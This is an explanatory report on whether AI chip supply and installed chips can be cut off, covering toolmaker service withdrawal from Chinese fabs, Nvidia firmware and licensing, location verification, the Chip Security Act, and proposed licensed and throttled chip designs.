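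Jinhua was unusually vulnerable to the withdrawal of service that appears to have caused its quick and lasting shutdown. Its machines were new, and its staff still depended on the toolmakers to install and tune them. It had no mature manufacturing process, and in the same week it also lost the partner developing one. A fab that has been running for years has a trained maintenance staff and a store of parts. Jinhua's collapse is therefore good evidence that a toolmaker can stop a fab from starting, but much weaker evidence that it can stop one that already works.

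In October 2022, new American rules barred US persons, meaning citizens, residents and companies, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Lam Research and KLA, a maker of inspection machines, pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main producer of flash memory. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant. ASML's annual report still lists limits on the support US persons can give advanced Chinese fabs.

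The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, and press reports over the next few months described job cuts and a delay to its second fab. But as far as is publicly known, its existing production did not stop, and by early 2025 it was selling a newer generation of memory with more layers than its 2022 chips. The loss of toolmaker service seems to have damaged its growth much more than its existing production.

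SMIC's factories also kept running. The company made the seven-nanometre processor in the Huawei phone that surprised American officials in August 2023, ten months after the rules. Its sales fell about 13% in 2023, during an industry-wide slump, then reached a record of about $8 billion in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC is now developing a five-nanometre process that costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. Poorer servicing of American machines may have contributed to those yields, but making such chips without EUV would produce low yields anyway.

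Fouquet was presumably thinking of fabs like these when he mentioned other toolmakers, and the fabs' experience partly supports him. They lost American service on etching, deposition and inspection machines, where Chinese substitutes are better and there are more foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but not with their American staff. American companies could also keep working in less advanced fabs, which may be why Chiu wrote in October 2026 of continued "allied and U.S. servicing" in China.

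No fab making advanced chips is known to have lost ASML's service completely for long enough to show what would happen. Based on the Chinese cases, an established fab is very unlikely to stop completely within weeks. But those cases don't rule out a serious decline over a year or two, once the lasers and stages start to wear out.

### A simple model of an unserviced fleet

How quickly a fleet of tools declines depends on how often critical parts fail and whether anyone can replace them. A simple model can show this, but its numbers are illustrative because chipmakers and toolmakers do not publish the failure rates a real forecast would need.

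Suppose that each machine has one critical part, which fails on average every 12 months, and that nobody can replace it. Suppose also that failures come at random, so a machine that has run for ten months is no more likely to fail next week than one repaired yesterday. The share of machines still running after t months is then:

share running = e^(−t/12)

This gives 78% of machines still running after three months, 61% after six and 37% after twelve. Half have stopped after a little more than eight months, but the average life is 12 months because a minority run for years. About 5% are still running after three years. So even with no repairs, an average life of 12 months would not make every machine inoperable within a year.

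Real parts age, which can make the decline steeper. Fedasiuk and Torres describe maintenance every six months. If every machine stopped on the date of its first missed service, and those dates were spread evenly, half the fleet would be down after three months and all of it after six. That is unlikely, because a machine that misses a service may just become slower and less accurate for a while, and local engineers could do at least part of the maintenance.

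#### Adding spare parts

A stock of spares delays the decline. If the fabs share their spares, every machine can keep running until the stock runs out, apart from short stops for repairs. A fleet of 343 machines whose critical part lasts a year on average would use about 29 parts a month. A stock of 172, or half a part per machine, would last about six months, and then the same decline would begin. One spare per machine would last about a year.

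Sharing spares would keep more machines running. If each machine had its own spare that no other machine could use, some spares would sit unused beside working machines while other machines ran out. About 74% of machines would be running after 12 months, compared with nearly 100% if spares went wherever they were needed. Rival chipmakers might be reluctant to share, but a government facing a cut-off could order them to.

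The number of critical spare parts that Chinese fabs hold is not public. They have had time to buy them, since Fortune (2024) reported in April of that year that the United States was pushing for a service ban. Announcing a ban months in advance also lets customers stockpile more parts, provided that the vendor still sells to them.

#### Stripping dead machines for parts

Fabs can also take working parts from broken machines, which engineers call cannibalisation. In the model above this would not help, because every machine breaks down when the same kind of part fails, so no broken machine contains a working one.

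Now suppose each machine has four kinds of critical part, all equally likely to fail, and still breaks down once every 12 months on average. Each kind of part then lasts 48 months on average. A good stage from a machine with a broken laser can replace a broken stage in another machine. With perfect swapping in a large fleet, the share of machines running after t months is e^(−t/48), which is 78% after a year, compared with 37% without swapping.

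That figure is generous, because every swap risks upsetting the alignment and a part from one model may not fit another. Stripping machines for parts would help most if different parts failed in different machines. It would help least if one part, such as the laser, failed much more often than the rest, because spares of that part would soon run out.

#### Slow replacement instead of none

Suppose finally that the fab can get every part it needs from unauthorised suppliers, but waits an average of three months for each one. The share of tools running then falls from 100% and settles at 12/(12 + 3), or 80%. It would settle at 92% with a one-month wait and 67% with a six-month wait.

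| Assumption | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spares and no replacements | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Shared stock of half a spare per machine | 100% | 100% | 61% | 22% |
| Shared stock of one spare per machine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Four kinds of critical part, dead machines stripped | 94% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| Every part available after an average three-month wait | 86% | 82% | 80% | 80% |

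The slow-replacement case is close to what Fouquet describes, and the case with no spares is a milder version of the experts' one-year prediction. The two cases differ mainly in the supply of parts. A ban that removed ASML's engineers but still allowed shipments of lasers and stages would leave most of the machines running for years. To shut down most of them within a year, governments would have to stop the vendors, their subsidiaries and second-hand dealers from supplying parts, and Chinese stocks of parts would have to be small.

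Lithography machines have no fixed lifespan, and second-hand parts can keep old ones running for decades. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* reports that about 95% of its PAS 5500 machines, a family dating from the 1990s, are still in use, or about 1,800 machines. ASML refurbishes many of these and sells refurbished parts for others, so a fleet without its support would do worse, especially one of immersion machines, which are more complex.

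### EUV machines and the chips that fail first

An EUV machine in a captured Taiwanese fab would fit the pessimistic assumptions better. ASML has no competitor that makes EUV parts, and so few machines exist that there is little second-hand market. The machines also wear in ways that DUV machines do not. For example, tin from the plasma gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and someone has to clean or replace it. The quick failure that Bloomberg's sources predicted is therefore plausible, though they gave no number of days or months. However, an occupier could strip parts from other machines in TSMC's large fleet.

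In China, AI chip output would only roughly track the number of working machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 could in theory support several million seven-nanometre wafers a year. Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million AI logic dies would take 160,000 wafers even if each wafer yielded only ten good dies. The capacity estimate assumes that machines run nonstop at full speed, so the real margin is much smaller. Still, China could lose many machines and protect Huawei's supply if the government prioritised AI chips over phone and car chips.

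A lithography machine can lose accuracy once its maker stops servicing it. It may no longer align layers well enough for a seven-nanometre chip but still work for older designs, which tolerate larger errors. Some machines that a survey would count as running would therefore be useless for AI chips, and fabs would have to save their best parts and most experienced engineers for the machines that print the finest layers.

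## Firmware, drivers and licences in today's AI chips

AI chips already in data centres would keep working if the fabs shut down, and only software controlled by their maker could disable them remotely. Nvidia makes most of these chips, which depend on it for signed firmware, a driver, programming libraries and sometimes paid licences. Nvidia can refuse to supply new versions of any of these, but it has no publicly known way to stop a chip that already runs on the old ones.

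### What Nvidia could withhold

| Layer | What Nvidia could do | Would an installed cluster notice? | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Retire a signing key, or raise the minimum firmware version | Only if the operator installs the update | At the next restart after the update |
| Firmware and driver | Stop issuing fixes | Barely, at first | Months to years |
| Firmware and driver | Issue a version that limits or stops the chip | Only if the operator installs it | At the next restart, or on a date set in advance |
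| CUDA libraries | Keep back new versions | When the operator wants newer software or newer chips | A year or more |
| Paid licences | Decline to renew | Virtual machines slow down, but most training clusters carry on | About a day after the last licence lease |
| Support contracts | Stop sending engineers and replacements | As chips fail | Probably under a tenth of the chips in a year |

When an Nvidia H100 powers up, a program fixed in the silicon runs the secure boot check on the firmware stored on the same circuit board. The driver then loads additional firmware into a control processor inside the chip, which also checks its signature. The additional firmware comes in the driver package, so an operator who keeps a copy can restart the whole cluster without contacting Nvidia.

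Secure boot alone would accept any firmware Nvidia had ever signed, including old versions with known security holes, so chipmakers add rollback protection. The chip stores a minimum version number, usually in fuses that it can blow but never restore, and rejects older firmware. Key revocation works similarly. Blowing a fuse retires one of the public keys in the chip, and firmware that relies on that key no longer starts.

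In principle, a maker could permanently disable a chip by using these fuses to retire every key the chip accepts. But only signed code running on the chip can blow the fuses, so the instruction has to arrive in an update. If the operator stops installing updates, the fuses stay as they are.

Customers can't write their own firmware. The volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's graphics cards, ran into this in 2014, when Nvidia began to require signatures on more of its firmware. For years their driver could not raise the clock speed of many newer cards, which stayed at the slow speed they started with. A country cut off from Nvidia would start with working firmware, but it would similarly be unable to fix any faults it found later.

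Nvidia has also used firmware to restrict what a chip does. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, but it then accidentally removed the limiter in a test driver it posted online. Customers bought those cards with the limit in place, so the episode is evidence that Nvidia can build selective limits, but not that it can impose them on a chip it has already delivered.

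An operator would find it easier to keep its existing driver than to replace it. An installed copy keeps working, and Nvidia supports some data centre versions for three years. Without new versions, the operator would slowly accumulate unpatched security holes and have trouble upgrading the host's operating system. It could manage both problems by leaving the system unchanged and keeping it off the internet.

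CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Frameworks such as PyTorch, in which researchers write most AI models, call CUDA libraries to multiply matrices and pass data between chips. The libraries are free to download, and an installed copy needs no activation. Their licence terms limit what customers may do, but Nvidia enforces them through lawyers, and the software keeps working after a breach. Nvidia's control lies in releasing new versions, because each new generation of chip needs newer libraries and a newer driver. A customer with smuggled Vera Rubin chips, the latest generation, would therefore need to obtain current software, which would not be hard because every legitimate customer has the same files.

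#### Licences that do expire

Nvidia sells some software that checks for a licence. Its virtual GPU product divides one chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server, by default for about a day, and renews it while running. A machine that can't get a licence works normally for roughly 20 minutes after starting, then loses performance in stages.

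This is licence expiry in a commercial product, and it works on Nvidia's AI chips as well as its graphics cards. But the customer can run the licence server inside its own network and load purchased licences onto it by hand from a file. The server then keeps issuing licences until the subscription ends, which may be years away. Large training clusters mostly don't need the product, because they give whole chips to one job. They mostly don't need Nvidia AI Enterprise either, a paid bundle of supported software with a list price of $4,500 per chip per year. An operator that lost it could do most of the same work with free software.

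Support contracts matter more as a cluster ages. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 220 of them. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips, a rate of about 9% a year. Most of these faults don't destroy the chip, so the real figure is probably lower.

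### Refusing an update and stopping a machine

To stop a running cluster through its firmware, Nvidia would have to write and sign a version that stops the chips from working, perhaps only those with certain serial numbers, and the operator would then have to install it. The driver package is the obvious route because it already carries firmware and operators install it routinely.

An update that disabled chips immediately would stop very few of them. Operators usually try a new version on a handful of machines first, and many avoid changing anything in the middle of a training run. Once the first machines failed, operators would go back to the previous version, unless the update had also blown the rollback fuses. An update with a hidden shutdown date would disable more machines, all at the same moment, but Nvidia would have to distribute it months ahead and keep the date secret from its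 customers' engineers. It would also work only once, because every operator, including American ones, would then have reason to refuse Nvidia's updates.

The quick method works only if the target unknowingly helps, and withholding updates takes months or years to have much effect. Neither method resembles the remote shut-off that Chinese officials in 2025 accused Nvidia of building.

### The dispute over the H20

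Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of the H100, for China to stay within American export limits. The US government blocked sales of the chip in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

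The regulator cited no technical findings of its own. It pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in advanced chips, and to American AI experts who, it said, had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips was mature. The Chinese case against buying American chips thus came from people arguing for American controls. In May, Reuters had reported that one such advocate, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, believed much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted a rule to prevent unlicensed chips from booting.

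Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded in a commentary that Nvidia needed to provide convincing proof. Nvidia published a longer denial in English and Chinese in early August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the writer of that denial as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

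Reber's Nvidia post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. It states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not" have kill switches and backdoors, and argues that building one in would create a security flaw. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure brings down the system. A kill switch is a single point of failure by design, because anyone who learned to trigger it could turn off every chip that had it. Those chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI. Reber recalls that when researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them. He thinks deliberately requiring a new flaw would be perverse.

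Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It gave users strong encryption but let the government obtain the keys. Reber says that researchers found flaws that let attackers tamper with it. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. A kill switch might similarly expose innocent customers to hackers while the intended target found a way around it.

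Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that works on every chip and relies on one key. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ published two Nvidia certificates for signing Windows programs, not chip firmware, and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. But Nvidia's firmware keys already create a milder form of the danger. Anyone who stole them could sign malicious firmware that Nvidia's chips would accept, and would then need only a way to install it. A switch that required physical access, or approval from several parties, would also avoid much of the danger Reber describes.

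His post does not rule out Nvidia's signed firmware or its licences that slow a virtual machine when they lapse. He objects to hardware that can disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent, and he contrasts this with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. The denial is probably true as worded. Nvidia would have risked its business in every country by hiding a switch, and one engineer or clever customer could have exposed it. Beijing later discouraged purchases of the chip despite the denial.

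### What outsiders can check

A customer can rule out some kinds of remote-disable switch fairly well. It can record all traffic leaving a server and look for contact with Nvidia or, better, disconnect the cluster. If the chips keep working offline for a year, they probably don't need licence renewals more often than that.

It's much harder to show that no dormant switch exists. Nvidia has published the source code of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's core, but much of the work that part once did has moved to the chip's control processor, whose firmware is closed. A laboratory could take the chip apart and photograph it layer by layer, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a circuit triggered by one secret number would look much like any other. Trial and error can't find that number either.

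The *People's Daily* was therefore asking for something that Nvidia could not fully provide. Opening its firmware to Chinese inspectors would help, but they would be checking one version, and Nvidia could sign another the next day. Proving that a remote shutdown exists would be easier, because a working demonstration on one H20 would be enough. China has thousands of these chips and skilled engineers, but it has published no such demonstration. This is decent evidence against a simple switch, but rather weak evidence against a well-hidden one.

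### Fleet Intelligence and location verification

In December 2025, four months after its denial, Nvidia announced software that customers could choose to install, and told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), it is free for owners and tenants of Nvidia's three latest generations of data centre chip: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

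To use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, an operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each host computer. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power draw, memory errors and how busy each chip is, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Operators want this data mainly to spot failing or idle chips. The agent only reads data and does not change the host's settings, so Fleet Intelligence as released cannot disable anything. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends.

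Fleet Intelligence can also check the firmware through attestation. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running and signs it with its own secret key. Nvidia's service confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A pass shows that this particular chip is running unmodified firmware. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H20, the product that alarmed Beijing, is a Hopper chip, so the tool could not give this proof for it.

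Attestation gives Nvidia one way to stop software that depends on it from using a chip. Some customers rent chips in a mode that hides their data from the data centre's owner, and their software may refuse to send data to a chip that fails attestation. If Nvidia withdrew its approval of a chip, that software would stop using it, possibly within minutes. But the refusal happens in the customer's own program, so a customer who trusted the machine could remove the check.

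A signature identifies a chip but doesn't locate it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence judges location from the readings that servers send and from communication delays. The second method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a server at a known place sends a question and the reply comes back after a time t, the chip can be no further away than

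maximum distance = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server there. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, provided that the chip itself has to sign the answer. Someone who extracted the chip's key could put a computer near the server and answer from there.

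Signals take detours through real networks, which makes the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so chips rented by a Chinese company in Malaysia would pass the test.

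#### From optional to required

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said the purpose was to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gives no start date, list of chips or penalty for operators that refuse.

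Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. New American rules on remote access had taken effect on 19 November. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, they require a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies barred from buying them. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In October, Nvidia was still calling the known diversion insignificant.

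The requirement is hard to reconcile with Reber's post, which defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control. A neocloud in Singapore that wants Nvidia's chips will no longer have that choice. It will probably accept, since otherwise it would have to buy from someone else or not at all. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped get shipments approved.

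Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of these were B200s, each worth about two and a half H100s, they would make up less than 2% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The coverage will grow, but smugglers won't install its agent. The tool is more likely to catch them indirectly, when chips that a neocloud bought fail to report. Nvidia or BIS could then send an inspector or refuse to supply that customer again, but the missing chips would keep running.

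### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to build location verification into the chips before exporting them, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its location check.

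The bill left out the rule against booting unlicensed chips that Foster had proposed earlier that month. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft puts off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. If the bill passed in that form, the US government would know more about where chips were but would have no new power to stop them from working.

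The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that it also mandates no particular technology and allows periodic on-site audits, which would suit data centres deliberately kept offline. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the draft offered three options by November 2026: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and "pings", in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. Pings are the hardest to evade, and CSET judged them the most cost-effective.

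The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he privately discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster said he had not asked why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

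This is the recollection of one man, a sponsor of the bill, but it is believable because Nvidia was by then distributing a tool that does a version of the job. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as calling software location verification "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes exist on H100s. The association's objection and Foster's account may both be fair, since they concern different questions. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is plainly feasible, but nobody has shown that the same methods would work across millions of chips against a government trying to defeat them. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

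The bill had not passed by mid-November 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the article, lists it as one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence authorisation act. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the licence was valid before the chip could connect. This would give the US government a form of licence expiry over chips already in use, which nothing in the Chip Security Act does, and Nvidia would have to build the mechanism into chips before selling them.

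## Designs for AI chips that stop without a fresh licence

Foster's planned bill would require AI chips to have a licence to run. No chip on the market is publicly known to need one, but researchers had worked out how such a chip might function before Foster proposed the rule. In January 2024 two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), each published a report on this approach, known as offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a specific design that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Once that firmware is on the chip, the owner can't prevent a halt by unplugging a cable or ignoring later updates.

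### How a licence keeps a chip running

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file that names one chip, carries its own serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step.) A regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. After secure boot, the chip goes through the following steps:

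1. It looks in its memory for a licence it has not used.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
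5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

In the second step, checking the chip's name prevents one licence from unlocking thousands of chips. Checking the serial number prevents an owner from reusing the same licence indefinitely, and checking the signature prevents people from forging licences.

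To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip IDs and any other information the regulator requires, such as the chips' location and purpose. The regulator signs new licences, which the chipmaker can distribute from its existing servers. Owners of data centres with no internet connection can apply by email or a web portal and carry the licence files in. Petrie would rather not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because a company worried about bad publicity might be reluctant to refuse customers.

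Running out of licences does not damage the chips, and an operator could resume training from the last save once new licences arrived, because training software regularly saves its progress to storage. A chip that loses power loses whatever remained of its current licence, because the design keeps the meter in memory that is erased when the power goes off.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track the time a chip spends in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a meter could count, including energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. Counting these would help a regulator limit AI training without limiting weather forecasting. A cycle counter cannot distinguish between the two, but this doesn't matter if the aim is only to turn chips on or off.

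### What the hardware needs, and Petrie's timetable

Petrie ranks five hardware features by how much the design depends on them.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | Prevents the owner from loading firmware without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner can't alter | Stores the chip's ID and a record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
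| Attestation | Shows the regulator that old firmware no longer runs and that the owner is using licences, not saving them | Medium |
| Several independent meters | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging | Reveals physical interference to an inspector, or destroys the chip | Medium |

Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the features Petrie ranks highest. The documentation does not state how much tamper-resistant memory is free, which could limit the design. The safest place to record a used licence is the chip's one-way fuses, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of them may be unused. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licences that last at least 18 days. Weekly licences would use about 260 fuses over the same period.

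Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number whenever it needs permission, and the regulator signs it. The chip then needs no record of old licences, because an old signature never matches a new number. But the owner has to exchange messages with the regulator after every restart.

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and within a year could have the firmware on both new chips and chips already sold. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. The regulator could sign the same licences for both versions, so a government could start with firmware and switch to hardware later.

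Petrie acknowledges that the one-year figure is a rough estimate from public documents. It is plausible for the engineering, since the firmware only has to count cycles, whereas Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining had to detect what the chip was doing. Persuading or forcing owners to install the firmware could take much longer. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where governments can do so, and otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the licensed chip as a proposal.

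### How long a licence should last

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip running at about 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts:

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If a regulator stopped issuing licences today and no owner had any in reserve, the last chip would halt in 6.8 days. With renewal dates spread evenly, half the chips would halt within 3.4 days. Spare licences delay this. If each licence lasts L days and each chip has s spares, the chips halt between

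s × L and (s + 1) × L days

after the regulator stops. An owner with four spare licences per chip would therefore have between 27 and 34 days of normal work left.

The table quantifies the trade-off between halting chips quickly and limiting the burden on honest users, assuming a fleet of identical chips with evenly spread renewal dates.

| Licence length | Renewals per chip per year | Last chip halts, no spares | Last chip halts, one spare each | Chips stopped by a six-hour outage at the regulator, no spares |
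|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 100% |
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 2 days | 25% |
| 6.8 days | 54 | 6.8 days | 13.6 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days | 60 days | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days | 180 days | 0.3% |

Losing even the 4% could interrupt a large training run, because its chips constantly exchange results and wait for one another. Giving each chip one spare licence prevents this for any outage shorter than the licence's duration, but the chips then take longer to halt.

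Owners who expected a cut-off would want more than one spare licence. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing it more. This would keep the reserve small, but the regulator would have to insist on it from the start because it cannot recall licences already issued.

An owner could also make a licence last longer by slowing the chip's clock. At half speed, 10¹⁵ cycles take 13.6 days. This gains nothing for most training, because the chip does about half as much work per day. It might help with generating text from a trained model, which often depends more on memory speed than on processor speed. A meter that also counted data moved to and from memory would remove much of that advantage.

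A licence of about a week, with one spare, seems reasonable against theft and smuggling, where it matters little whether a stolen chip stops working after five days or twelve. It would work poorly for interrupting a dangerous training run. A regulator would need daily or shorter licences for that, and a signing service that almost never failed. On daily licences, the service would have to issue 100,000 a day for a single cluster of 100,000 chips. Computers can do this easily, but officials could not review each request, so renewal would be automatic unless someone intervened.

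### Off-switches spread across the chip

The firmware version relies on one meter and one halting mechanism, so someone who defeated either could run the chip indefinitely. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block needs its own authorisation and does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as sending a packet of data left or right. When a block's authorisation expires, it stops doing that work and the chip's results become useless.

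The security blocks are meant to require an attacker to succeed many times, whereas attackers of computer systems usually have to succeed only once. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to get past most of its blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then repeat the job on each additional chip.

To renew its licence, each block generates a random number that it will use only once. The owner sends the number to the licence issuer, which returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation and is zero whenever the chip powers on. Owners therefore could not stockpile licences on a disk. Any spare allowance would exist only inside a running chip, and a power cut would erase it.

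The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5%, to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. A larger practical objection is that each renewal sends roughly 10 kilobytes of data out of the building, and the operator of a secret or isolated data centre might worry about what else the data contained.

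In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari (2026) doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once a designer had added protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. Bank cards and payment terminals have needed considerable extra circuitry for this. Even at four times the size, however, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 2% of an H100, so the doubt concerns design effort more than space.

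Another proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), passes all the AI chip's data through a single guard processor, which runs the checks inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if it fails, all the checks fail. Nobody has published how much the guard processor would slow the chip. According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but the devices were not ready for deployment.

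### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, an AI chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal computing performance. This would effectively halt large-scale AI, because a 90-day training run would take about 25 years and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have the output of 1,000. But a chip running at 1% can still respond to its operator's commands, which should make it easier to diagnose a fault or load a new licence if the old one expired by mistake.

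Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue for slowing chips instead of shutting them down. They object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, restricting the fast memory close to the processor cut performance by as much as 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond, and the added circuitry was negligible.

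The limits are meant to restrain an AI system that misbehaves, so they would respond to a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. A hostile owner could block such a message, but designers could instead make the limits take effect when a licence expires. This would be less severe than RAND's version, because even an 80% cut would leave a cluster of 100,000 chips with the output of 20,000.

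### Intel On Demand as a precedent

RAND pointed to Intel On Demand as a similar commercial product, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use. Intel built its Xeon server processors with extra circuits for tasks such as compressing and moving data, but left some of them switched off until the customer paid. Customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay for metered use. To activate a feature, the customer downloaded a key and loaded it onto the processor. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* shows each processor's identification number, which plays the same role as the chip ID in Petrie's licence.

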